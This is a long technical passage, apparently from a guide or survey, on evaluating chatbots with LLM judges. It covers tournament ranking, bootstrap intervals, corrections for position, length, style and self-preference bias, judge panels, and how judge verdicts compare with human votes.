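Xu and colleagues used no anchor and had GPT-4 Turbo compare every pair of their 20 models. With both methods corrected for length, the Bradley-Terry ranking from these comparisons ordered 13 of the 190 pairs differently from Arena, compared with 17 for AlpacaEval's ranking. The improvement was modest and required ten times as many verdicts.

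To reduce the number of comparisons, they developed a tournament called SWIM. A new model first plays a random opponent, with the judge comparing the two on every instruction. After each match, the software estimates the new model's strength and picks the opponent closest in strength among those it hasn't played. The number of opponents needed grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of models, so a leaderboard of 64 models needs six. In their tests without the length correction, SWIM's rankings matched Arena's almost exactly as well as the full tournament's did.

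JudgeArena can use old Arena comparisons instead of a fixed anchor, so no single opponent decides the result. Lushtaku and colleagues had a judge compare each new model with various Arena models on prompts from the 140K set, 1,000 times in all, and combined the verdicts with existing human votes to estimate an Arena score. The new model's score comes from a judge, but its opponents' scores come largely from people, so any difference between the judge's preferences and people's affects only the new model.

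### Confidence intervals and ties

Whatever the opponents, a different sample of instructions would have given somewhat different scores. Bootstrapping estimates how different. For Model T's 500 instructions from the first example, it works like this:

1. Draw 500 instructions at random from the original 500, returning each one after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
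2. Compute T's win rate on this new set, using the verdicts the judge has already given.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and sort the results.
4. Discard the lowest 25 and the highest 25. The range that remains is the 95% confidence interval.

T's win rate is 62%, with an interval of about 58% to 66%. The models directly above and below it, at 65% and 58%, both fall within that interval.

If the judge sees both orders, its two verdicts on an instruction have to be drawn together. Treating them as independent could make the interval up to 30% too narrow. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* used 100 rounds of resampling, so each end of an interval depended on the two or three most extreme results. Lushtaku and colleagues used 1,000 rounds, which adds almost no computation because it requires no new verdicts from the judge.

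Arena-Hard counts two models as separated only if their confidence intervals don't overlap. This is stricter than necessary. With intervals of four points either way, the models have to be more than eight points apart. A paired bootstrap is more sensitive because it compares the models on the same instructions. Each round draws a random sample of instructions, computes both models' win rates on it, and records the difference. If the 95% interval for the difference includes zero, the benchmark should report a tie.

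Suppose Model V scores 58%, four points behind Model T. For simplicity, assume that whenever the verdicts on the two models differ, one model beat the anchor and the other lost to it.

| | T does better | V does better | Same verdict | 95% interval for T's lead | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T and V are unrelated | 100 | 80 | 320 | −1 to 9 points | tie |
| T is a slightly modified V | 55 | 35 | 410 | 0.3 to 7.7 points | T ahead |

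A four-point lead is more convincing when the two models rarely get different verdicts than when they often do. Readers can't see this difference from the lead alone or from the models' separate intervals.

Results from Lushtaku and colleagues show why a leaderboard needs intervals. On AlpacaEval, Olmo 3 7B Think clearly led the ordinary Olmo 3 7B, scoring 54% (51% to 58%) against 44% (41% to 47%). On the first version of Arena-Hard, the Think model scored 53% (48% to 57%) and the ordinary model 51% (46% to 55%). The Arena-Hard result should count as a tie unless a paired test shows otherwise, even though a table sorted by score would put the Think model first.

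Ties don't always sort models into separate groups. T may tie with V, and V with a weaker model, while T clearly beats the weaker one. Giving each model a range of possible ranks, as LMArena now does, handles this better than a single shared rank. Testing many pairs also produces false winners. If 22 models were equally good, tests at a 5% threshold would still produce a winner in about 12 of the 231 pairs. A Holm correction, which Brocai and Becker applied when comparing judges, reduces this risk by requiring stronger evidence as the number of tests grows.

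The bootstrap only accounts for the choice of instructions. If the judge favours T for its long responses, that advantage is present in every round, and adding instructions narrows the interval without removing the bias.

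## Detecting and correcting the judge's biases

The basic test for bias in a judge is to change something that shouldn't matter and see whether the verdict changes. This works well for the order of the responses, because swapping them leaves their content intact. The test is harder to apply to length and formatting, because people also care about those, and to self-preference, because a judge may favour its own response for being better.

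### Position

To test for position bias, researchers have the judge compare each pair of responses twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picks whichever response appears first both times, its verdicts conflict, because it has chosen a different model's response each time.

A judge's output is partly random, so some verdicts would change even without a swap. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore also sent each judge the same prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed after a swap. If a judge changes 12% of its verdicts after a swap and 9% on repetition, only 3 percentage points are due to position. On 439 questions, five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly changed their verdicts when the responses swapped places.

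But each of those questions came with one response already known to be better, and order probably matters more when the responses are close in quality. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMAdBench*, had eight recent judges compare versions of a response that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. Swapping the order changed 31% of verdicts on average, and 24% for the most stable judge. On summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that, when ties were not allowed, GPT-OSS 120B contradicted itself after a swap in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek V3.1 in 53%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports 56% for GPT-5.2 on one set of long responses.

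A judge's bias on one kind of material is also a poor guide to its bias on another. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured 21 judges on MT-Bench, three of which also appear in the advertising study. The table shows how many percentage points the first response's share of wins was from 50%. The advertising column covers overall preference between versions with labelled advertisements and excludes ties.

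| Judge | MT-Bench | Advertisement placement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 12.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 | 0.6 |

GPT-5.4 was the most biased of the three judges on MT-Bench and the least biased on advertisements, so benchmark makers should run the test on their own instructions. They should count contradictory verdicts as well as measure the overall lean, because a judge that favours the first response on some pairs and the second on others can look neutral on average. On the advertisements, GPT-5.4 had almost no overall lean but still changed 13% of its verdicts when the order of the responses was swapped.

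Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal a judge's position bias. In the MT-Bench study, Qwen3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly identical verdicts each time they judged the same pair in the same order, yet their position biases were 19.2 and 12.5 points, respectively.

### What to do with contradictory verdicts

Suppose Model T beats the anchor in both orders on 250 instructions and loses in both orders on 150. On the other 100, the judge picks whichever response comes second. T's win rate then depends on how the benchmark handles those 100:

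| Method | T's win rate |
|---|---|
| One order, T always first | 250 / 500 = 50% |
| One order, T always second | 350 / 500 = 70% |
| Both orders, a contradiction counts as half a win | 300 / 500 = 60% |
| Both orders, contradictions dropped | 250 / 400 = 62.5% |

Counting a contradiction as half a win is usually best. Dropping contradictions pushes every win rate away from 50%, because most of the dropped pairs are close. Arena-Hard's first version keeps both verdicts as separate comparisons, so two opposite verdicts largely cancel.

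If the judge may declare ties, some contradictions show up as a tie in one order and a win in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* counts these cases separately and also reports how often the judge names the same winner in both orders. The last figure is needed because a judge that always declared a tie would be perfectly consistent but useless for comparing outputs.

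Running both orders doubles the number of verdicts, and it can't show which answer is better when the two verdicts contradict each other. If half of the pairs end in contradictions, the ranking depends almost entirely on the other half.

A cheaper method is to show each pair once, in random order, and add a term δ for the first position to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B + \delta)}}$$

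Here A is the response shown first. *DIAL* (2026) traces the idea to a 1977 paper. Ai and colleagues used a version that also allows for ties and estimated δ at −0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on labelled advertisements. At that value, if ties are ignored, the first of two equally good versions would win only about 30% of the time. The ranking then uses the strengths without δ. This halves the number of verdicts needed, but it assumes the position bias is the same on every pair, and it fails if some models always appear first.

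Developers can also train a judge to ignore order. In one stage of training FairJudge, Yang and colleagues changed the order, length or formatting of responses without changing their meaning. Leaving this stage out lowered agreement with human labels from 76.8% to 75.7%. This difference is small and doesn't show how much the biases themselves fell.

### Length

The most direct test for length bias is to pad a response with text that adds nothing. *Judging the Judges* (2026) did this with five judges, using a scale on which 0 means no preference and positive numbers mean a preference for the longer response. Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter response at −0.12. The paper also compared complete responses with truncated ones. All five judges preferred the complete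 version in 88% to 100% of cases, so a preference for longer responses is partly justified.

Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse response in 500 pairs, to detect judges that reward padding, and the better response in another 500, to detect judges that penalize it. Each bias causes mistakes in only one of the two sets.

Norman and colleagues instead measured the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict on ordinary MT-Bench pairs. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they conclude that length bias has become much smaller since 2023. A correlation so close to zero is surprising, though, because more complete answers tend to be longer. The padding test is better evidence of bias because it holds the useful content constant.

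### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois and colleagues corrected AlpacaEval's win rates by modelling how the judge's preference depends on length. For model *m*, baseline *b* and instruction *x*, the regression is

$$P(m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\!\left(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\text{len}_m - \text{len}_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\kappa_x\right)$$

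where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e^(−u)) turns any number into a probability. The formula has three parts:

- θ is a model's general strength, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- The middle term is the effect of length. *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences, and the coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the preference. The tanh function levels off, so a response that is ten standard deviations longer counts hardly more than one that is two longer.
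- κ describes how difficult the instruction is, and ψ how much a model's performance depends on that difficulty.

After fitting the regression, the software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each instruction and averages the results. This estimates what the win rate would have been if the model's responses had been as long as the baseline's.

For example, suppose Model T leads the baseline by 0.2 in strength, φ is 0.5, T's response is one standard deviation longer, and the instruction term is zero. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the length term adds 0.38, and T's predicted win probability is σ(0.58), or 64%. Without the length term it is σ(0.2), or 55%.

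The correction needs no new verdicts, but its weakness is that response lengths were not randomly assigned. If T's longer responses are often better because they cover more of the question, φ will include some of that real advantage, and the correction will remove it.

### WildBench's 500-character rule

WildBench uses a simpler correction, which changes a verdict of "slightly better" to a tie if the favored response is more than 500 characters longer than the other. The table shows this rule applied to Model T's ten invented verdicts from the earlier scoring example, with length differences added. A positive difference means T's response was longer than the anchor's.

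| Verdict on T | Length difference, characters | Original value | Value under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| much better | +900 | +1 | +1 |
| much better | +200 | +1 | +1 |
| slightly better | +700 | +0.5 | 0 |
| slightly better | +650 | +0.5 | 0 |
| slightly better | +150 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| tie | +300 | 0 | 0 |
| slightly worse | −600 | −0.5 | 0 |
| slightly worse | −100 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| slightly worse | +400 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
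| much worse | −800 | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0.10** | **0.05** |

T loses the credit for two slight wins and the penalty for one slight loss, so its score falls by half, from 10 to 5 on WildBench's leaderboard, which multiplies scores by 100. The first win still counts in full, on the assumption that length alone wouldn't make a response "much better".

The rule is easy to explain and apply, but it is crude. It cancels a slight win if the winning response is 501 characters longer than the other, but not if it is 499 characters longer. It also uses the same threshold for responses of every length, although 500 characters is a sixth of a 3,000-character essay and could be half of a short email.

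Lin and colleagues tried limits of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 characters, and no limit, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with Arena's scores. The evidence for this choice is weak, because the correlation across 14 models was 0.976 with the rule and 0.973 without it. Visitors to the leaderboard can set their own limit, so someone who prefers concise responses can choose a lower one.

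Lin and colleagues also argue that WildBench isn't biased toward long responses, because Llama 2 70B ranks 33rd and Llama 3 70B ranks 5th even though their responses are nearly equal in length. This shows that length doesn't determine the ranking, but it provides little evidence about whether 500 extra characters could decide a comparison between two similar models.

### Why some of the length effect should stay

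In WildBench's data, the average length of a model's responses correlated with its Arena score at 0.55. With only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.84. The correlation could mean that voters like longer responses, that stronger models write more, or both. In any of these cases, a benchmark that removed all influence of length from its scores would probably predict votes less well.

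Length can also be part of quality, so a judge that prefers longer responses because they contain more information isn't biased. If a user asks three questions, a response that answers all three should beat a shorter one that skips the third. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier argument, based on a breakdown of win rates, that longer responses win mainly because of the added information.

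The right correction therefore depends on what the score is for. A benchmark meant to predict human votes should remove only the part of the judge's length preference that exceeds people's own. Its makers could estimate both preferences by fitting the same regression to the judge's verdicts and to human votes on the same pairs. A benchmark meant to measure content apart from presentation can remove the whole length effect, but its makers should then compare the result with an Arena ranking corrected the same way.

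### Formatting and style control

Chatbots format their responses with Markdown, a set of symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists. The Arena-Hard paper tested whether a judge rewards this formatting by telling models to use as much Markdown as possible or none at all, then comparing their scores. It ran similar tests with instructions to be chatty or to explain everything in as much detail as possible.

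Their correction, style control, adds style to the Bradley-Terry model in the same way as the position term above. In the ordinary model, the log-odds that response A beats response B are the difference in strength between the two models. Style control adds a term for each of four features:

$$\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4$$

The features are length in tokens and the density of headings, bold text and lists. Each *z* is the relative difference between the responses,

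$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

which the software then puts on a common scale. For responses of 600 and 400 tokens, *z* is 0.2 before this scaling. A gap of 20 tokens gives 0.02 between responses of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between 20 and 40. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps as equal.

The software estimates the strengths and the four γ coefficients together, then ranks the models by strength alone. This ranking estimates which model would win if both responses had the same style. The software can separate strength from style because each model's responses vary in length and formatting, and the coefficients are the same for all models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* found that length had the largest effect of the four.

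The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 70B with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| Extra instruction to the model | Average tokens | Ordinary score | Score with style control |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| as much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| be chatty | 623 | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| as much Markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| no Markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for more detail raised the ordinary score by 9 points, and style control removed the whole gain. The detailed versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash also scored above the plain ones before style control and below them after it. Researchers have also shown that people can deliberately game LLM judges, so a high score does not always mean better responses.

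The correction was less accurate for Markdown. Extra Markdown had raised the ordinary score by only 0.4 points, but style control lowered it to 6.8 points below the plain version's. Perhaps the instruction made the responses worse. The regression may also have corrected for an advantage the model never had, because it applies one average effect to every response. Across the five versions, style control reduced the gap between the highest and lowest scores from 16 points to 6.8.

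Like length control, style control needs no new verdicts, but it can correct only for the features it includes, and tone is not one of them. Lukassen and colleagues rewrote responses in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone and tested typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. When the better response had such a tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. These judges cost 37 times less than ordinary LLM judges from 2026 but were more biased, and all eight changed verdicts when the responses swapped places.

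### Separating self-preference from quality

If GPT-4 Turbo ranks itself first as a judge, it may be favouring its own responses or it may be right. Comparing its ratings with those of other judges is a first step towards telling which. On Arena-Hard, *UDA* (2025) found that judges rated their own responses anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges did, so the direction of a judge's self-bias can't be assumed.

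*Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts gold judgements, which stand in for a response's real quality, from the judge's scores for its own responses. If a judge gives itself 8.4 on average and the gold judgements average 7.9, the difference is 0.5. A lenient judge would overrate every model, so the same difference is worth computing for other models' responses. If that is also 0.5, the judge is lenient rather than biased toward itself.

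A judge can also appear to favour its own answers out of ignorance, because a model that answers a question incorrectly may overlook the same mistake when judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) accounts for this by also measuring how often the judge prefers an equally wrong answer from another model of similar ability. If the judge picks its own wrong answers 60% of the time and the other model's wrong answers 54% of the time, only the 6-point difference is evidence of self-preference.

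### Familiar text as a cause

Familiarity is a plausible cause of self-preference. A language model assigns a probability to each token in a text, and perplexity measures how improbable the text is to the model overall. A model's own responses almost always have low perplexity because it produced them by choosing probable tokens. If judges prefer low-perplexity text, they will favour their own responses, even without recognising them, and those of models trained on similar data.

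*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Wataoka and colleagues that connects self-preference to perplexity, as well as evidence that judges favour models that behave like them. Its own experiment covers judges and models from the same family, and records the probability the judge assigns to each response to see how much of the family preference that probability explains.

An experiment by Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, supports the same conclusion. They used a task in which models make selections instead of writing text, so the judges had no familiar style to prefer. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, self-preference disappeared. But labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labeling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

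These results don't show whether judges favour familiar wording or recognise their own style. Either way, a judge should never see the models' names, and benchmark makers should look for responses in which a model identifies itself. A model's style is still visible when its name is hidden, so the safest judge comes from a family that isn't on the leaderboard, which is hard to arrange when the leaderboard includes all the major developers. If only the judge's own responses are excluded, it still scores other models from its family.

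### Combining two judges

Arena-Hard's developers tried to balance self-preference by combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared five GPT models and four Claude models with their positions on Arena's ranking for hard prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo alone, the GPT models ranked an average of 0.6 places too high and the Claude models 1.0 place too low. With both judges, the GPT models were 0.4 places too low and the Claude models 0.5 places too high. (The paper gives the Claude averages as 0.8 and 0.4, apparently because it divided by five instead of four.)

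Combining two judges removed the tilt toward OpenAI, but it didn't bring these nine models closer to their human ranks. Counting differences in either direction, their ranks were off by a total of seven places with one judge and eight with two. Claude 2.1 alone moved up three places.

Across all 20 models in the test, the two judges did slightly better together than alone. Their combined ranking had a Spearman correlation of 96.5% with Arena's, compared with 93.2% for GPT-4 Turbo and 95.2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and separability rose to 89.5%. Combining judges requires a second full set of verdicts. The choice of second judge also matters, since Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B reached correlations of only 77.0% and 70.5% on their own.

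### Why larger panels add little

A panel cancels errors only if its members make different ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this on items with known correct labels. All nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, about 51 in all, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would be equally informative:

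$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k - 1)\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

At the same correlation, two judges are worth 1.44 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.56. The second judge therefore adds more per verdict than the next seven would.

Ai and colleagues found the same problem with preferences. Their eight judges included models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot, but a majority vote matched human labels only about as well as the best single judge did. The vote scored 47.9% and the best judge 48.1% on labelled advertisements, and 50.4% and 50.3% on unlabelled ones. They conclude that adding judges doesn't necessarily add independent measurements. Advertisement placement is an unusual task, so the result may not carry over fully to ordinary instructions.

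### Weighting judges by reliability

A majority vote also gives a poor judge as much influence as a good one. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a factor γₖ to the Bradley-Terry model for each judge *k*:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma_k(\xi_i - \xi_j)}}$$

If the better model leads by one unit, a judge with a factor of 2 prefers it 88% of the time, while a judge with a factor of 0.05 prefers it 51% of the time. The software estimates the factors and the models' strengths together from the judges' verdicts, without human labels. In one panel of eight judges, the factors ranged from 0.05 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 to 3.5 for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo.

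The researchers tested the method on early Chatbot Arena data, with ten judges and 20 models. The weighted ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.9955 with the human ranking, compared with 0.9699 without weights. Swapping three separate pairs of neighbours in the human ranking would also give a correlation of 0.9955. However, the models ranged from GPT-4 to the very weak LLaMA-13B, so they were easier to rank than the top models on a current leaderboard.

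Weighting requires enough verdicts from each judge to estimate that judge's factor, but if a panel already exists, it requires no extra verdicts. In simulations, weighting also gave more accurate confidence intervals. When judges differed in reliability, the unweighted model's intervals narrowed around the wrong values as the number of verdicts grew.

The factor measures how sharply a judge's verdicts follow the panel's overall ranking, which may itself be wrong. If most of the judges favour long responses, the ranking will too, and a judge that strongly shares this preference may receive a high weight. The method also assumes that judges' errors are independent once it has accounted for the models' strengths and the judges' factors, but the nine-judge study contradicts this. Detecting a bias that the whole panel shares requires outside evidence, such as human votes.

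## Checking single verdicts against human votes

How often a judge's verdicts match human votes depends on which pairs of responses are compared, who votes and how ties are handled. It also depends on how much people agree with one another, because no judge can match every vote when people disagree about the same pair.

### Setting up the check

The comparisons should use the benchmark's own instructions and pair models that are as close in strength as those the benchmark has to rank. Benchmark makers should report results for any pairs of a strong and a weak model separately, since almost any judge does well on those.

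If the judge and people agree 80% of the time, the margin of error on that rate is about 8 percentage points with 100 comparisons and about 4 with 400. The margin is wider if several comparisons share an instruction. Lushtaku and colleagues therefore resample whole instructions when they compute confidence intervals for verdict agreement.

The voters should resemble the people whose preferences the benchmark is meant to predict. Almost anyone can compare two emails to a landlord, but only a programmer can tell which of two bug fixes is safer. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions. Voters could see a reference solution for some mathematics and reasoning questions, and could skip up to five questions if they weren't confident. Skipping avoids random guesses but also removes hard comparisons, so benchmark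 makers should record how often voters skip questions.

One vote per comparison is enough to estimate how often the judge agrees with an individual voter, but estimating how often people agree with each other takes at least two votes on the same comparison. Three votes also produce a majority in most cases. A reasonable plan is 300 comparisons with three votes each, which would cost $900 at MT-Bench's rate of a dollar a question.

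People should vote before they see the judge's verdict. In the MT-Bench study, when a person's vote disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed them GPT-4's explanation. Voters called the explanation reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some explanations may have pointed out real mistakes and others may only have been persuasive, but a vote cast after reading one is no longer independent of the judge.

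Benchmark makers also need to decide how to handle ties before they see the results. They can count a tie as a third answer or drop every comparison that either the judge or the human called a tie. Dropping ties removes many of the hardest comparisons and raises the agreement figure, so it is best to report agreement both with and without ties, along with the number of comparisons dropped.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

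Raw agreement is the share of comparisons on which the judge and a person give the same answer. Some of it is luck, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side chooses each answer.

Suppose the judge and the voters agree on 80% of comparisons. If both choose response A half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60. If both choose A 70% of the time, chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and kappa falls to 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52.

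Kappa also depends on how the labels A and B are assigned. Suppose people prefer Model T to the anchor on 70% of instructions, and a judge picks T every time. The judge agrees with people on 70% of comparisons. If A always stands for T, chance agreement is also 70%, so kappa is 0. If the makers assign the labels at random, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.40, even though the judge hasn't compared any responses. Makers who randomize the labels should therefore also compute the kappa of a simple rule that always picks the stronger model.

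With ties as a third answer, chance agreement is lower, about 33% if all three answers are equally common. Agreement of 66% then gives a kappa of 0.49, about the same as 75% agreement gives when ties are excluded.

Krippendorff's alpha serves the same purpose, but it works with any number of voters, even if some votes are missing. It can also handle grades, counting a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 is again perfect agreement and 0 is chance level.

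A negative alpha means more disagreement than chance would produce, and often points to a fault in the setup. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, had models grade the toxicity of an online shop's chatbot from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 8B had an alpha of −0.54 with the human grades, partly because it reversed the scale. Flipping its grades raised alpha to 0.39. Replacing the short rubric in the prompt with the guideline written for the human annotators raised alpha to 0.64 for Llama, and from −0.40 to 0.76 for Qwen 3.5 9B. The guideline had mixed effects on grades for bias and personalization. Still, before rejecting a judge, it is worth checking that it had the same instructions as the human annotators.

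### What "over 80%" rested on

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human voters over 80% of the time, by their account as often as people agreed with each other. They had six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, answer the MT-Bench questions, and the 58 recruits cast about 3,000 votes on the answers. They also drew 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The MT-Bench figures below are for the first turn of each conversation.

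| Who is compared | Ties kept | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person, MT-Bench | 66% | 85% |
| Two people, MT-Bench | 63% | 81% |
| A person and the majority, MT-Bench | 81% | 90% |
| GPT-4 and a voter, Arena | 64% | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 and a voter, Arena | 54% | 83% |
| Claude v1 and a voter, Arena | 53% | 84% |
| Random answers | 33% | 50% |

The headline figure comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. Excluding them removed more than a third of the comparisons on both MT-Bench and Arena, including pairs on which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, which the researchers counted as ties. GPT-4 could therefore in effect abstain when it was unsure, while the recruits were told to use the tie button sparingly.

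Dropping ties also makes weak judges look almost as good as strong ones. On Arena, GPT-4's agreement with human votes was 10 points higher than GPT-3.5's with ties included, but only 4 points higher without them. GPT-3.5 gave a usable verdict less often, but when it did, the verdict usually matched the voter's preference.

A judge that is good at predicting the majority can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks A agrees with two of the three voters. Zheng and colleagues therefore also measured how often individuals agreed with the majority, which they treat as the upper limit for any judge. With ties kept, the limit was 81% and GPT-4 was 15 points below it. The limit is somewhat too high because each person's own vote helps to form the majority.

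Agreement also rose with the gap between the models. With ties dropped, it was about 70% for closely matched models and nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. The six models included some as different as GPT-4 and LLaMA-13B, so the average covers many easy pairs. The study is good evidence that, on such a mix, GPT-4 could predict a graduate student's vote about as well as another graduate student could, but it doesn't show the same for models of similar strength.

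### Much lower agreement on recent models

In August 2026, Lushtaku and colleagues reported kappas of only 0.11 to 0.17 on English comparisons between the 20 models with the most votes in the Arena 140K set. If the choice were always between two responses, each picked half the time, kappas this low would mean 56% to 59% agreement. A similar conversion gives GPT-4's 2023 results on Arena a kappa of about 0.46 with ties and 0.74 without.

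The paper describes the sample as 100 instructions, but it probably contains about 2,000 comparisons, 100 for each model. The margins of error would then be about 0.03, compared with 0.15 or more for only 100 comparisons, so the low values are unlikely to be due to chance.

The researchers also re-annotated 200 instructions in French and English themselves and reached a kappa of 0.2. They write that the judges do better than this, but the best judge in their table has a kappa of 0.17. With 200 instructions, the margin of error on the researchers' kappa is at least 0.1, so one can conclude at most that the judges and the researchers were about equally good at predicting Arena votes.

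Agreement is probably lower on the 140K set because its models are all strong, so few comparisons have an obvious winner, and not because judges have become worse since 2023. Many requests are also a matter of taste. One tenant may want a warm email and another a firm one, so both can vote sensibly for different responses.

Single votes are much noisier when the comparison is close. The table shows the best result a judge could achieve by always picking the response most users prefer, assuming no ties and evenly split labels.

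| Share of users who prefer the more popular response | Two users agree | Perfect judge agrees with one user | Perfect judge's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 0.80 |
| 70% | 58% | 70% | 0.40 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 0.20 |

Arena also collected only one vote per comparison in 2023, but this mattered less when nearly everyone would have chosen the same response. A judge with a kappa of 0.17 is almost as good as possible if users now split 60 to 40 on a typical comparison, but poor if they split 70 to 30. We can't tell from Arena's votes which split is correct, because each comparison has only one vote.

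Other data suggest that people often agree weakly about preferences, but not always this weakly. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports alpha between human annotators for 20 datasets. It was between 0.01 and 0.12 for preferences about generated images, video and speech, but 0.28 for MultiPref, which covers text responses from chatbots. A benchmark maker who finds a low kappa should therefore collect several votes on at least some of the comparisons before blaming the judge. Even a judge that is poor at single verdicts can produce a useful ranking.

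### Differences between tasks, annotators and languages

A judge's average agreement with people can hide large differences between tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) compared the judgments of 11 models with human labels in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets. GPT-4o, the strongest judge overall, had an average kappa of 0.28 on questions with fixed categories. Its kappa was 0.84 on ordinary examples of instruction following, 0.58 on examples designed to mislead a judge, and −0.24 on one set of chatbot conversations labelled for safety, though people didn't agree much with each other on those conversations either.

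Some of the low scores reflect refusals. Models often responded to medical safety questions with an explanation instead of a label. When a model gave no valid answer, Bavaresco and colleagues replaced it with a random label, which pulls kappa toward 0. A change to the prompt might fix the refusals.

On graded tasks, all the models agreed more closely with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, while experts apply stricter standards. The two groups mostly graded different datasets, so differences between the tasks could also explain the gap. Still, a judge that passes a check against non-expert votes may fail one against expert votes, so a benchmark with many legal or medical requests needs votes from experts in those fields.

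The models also agreed with people less on model-generated text, the only kind they judge in a chatbot benchmark, than on human-written text. JUDGE-BENCH is mostly in English and focuses on labels and grades rather than preferences between two responses. Its models are from 2024, so the individual scores are out of date, but the wide variation is a good reason to measure agreement separately for each category of instruction.

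Agreement between judges and human votes also varies by language. Lushtaku and colleagues tested three open judges on every language with at least 100 comparisons in the Arena and compar:IA data, using at most 200 per language. For three languages, the confidence interval for kappa included zero, so agreement might have been no better than chance. JudgeArena leaves these languages out by default.

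This is a sensible precaution, but samples of this size are too small to show that a judge is useless. With 100 comparisons, the margin of error is about as large as the best judges' kappa in English. Differences between languages are also hard to interpret. The researchers point out that speakers of one language may ask easier questions or read the responses more carefully, so a higher kappa doesn't prove that the judge understands that language better.

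### Consistent judges that disagree with people

Running a judge several times to see whether its verdicts are stable is much cheaper than collecting human votes. In September 2026, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* tested whether stable verdicts are a sign of quality, using two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each judge graded 300 responses from 0 to 100, three times each, and nine people graded the same responses.

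| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with the same grade all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with the average human grade | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average grade compared with people's | 23 points higher | 10 points higher |

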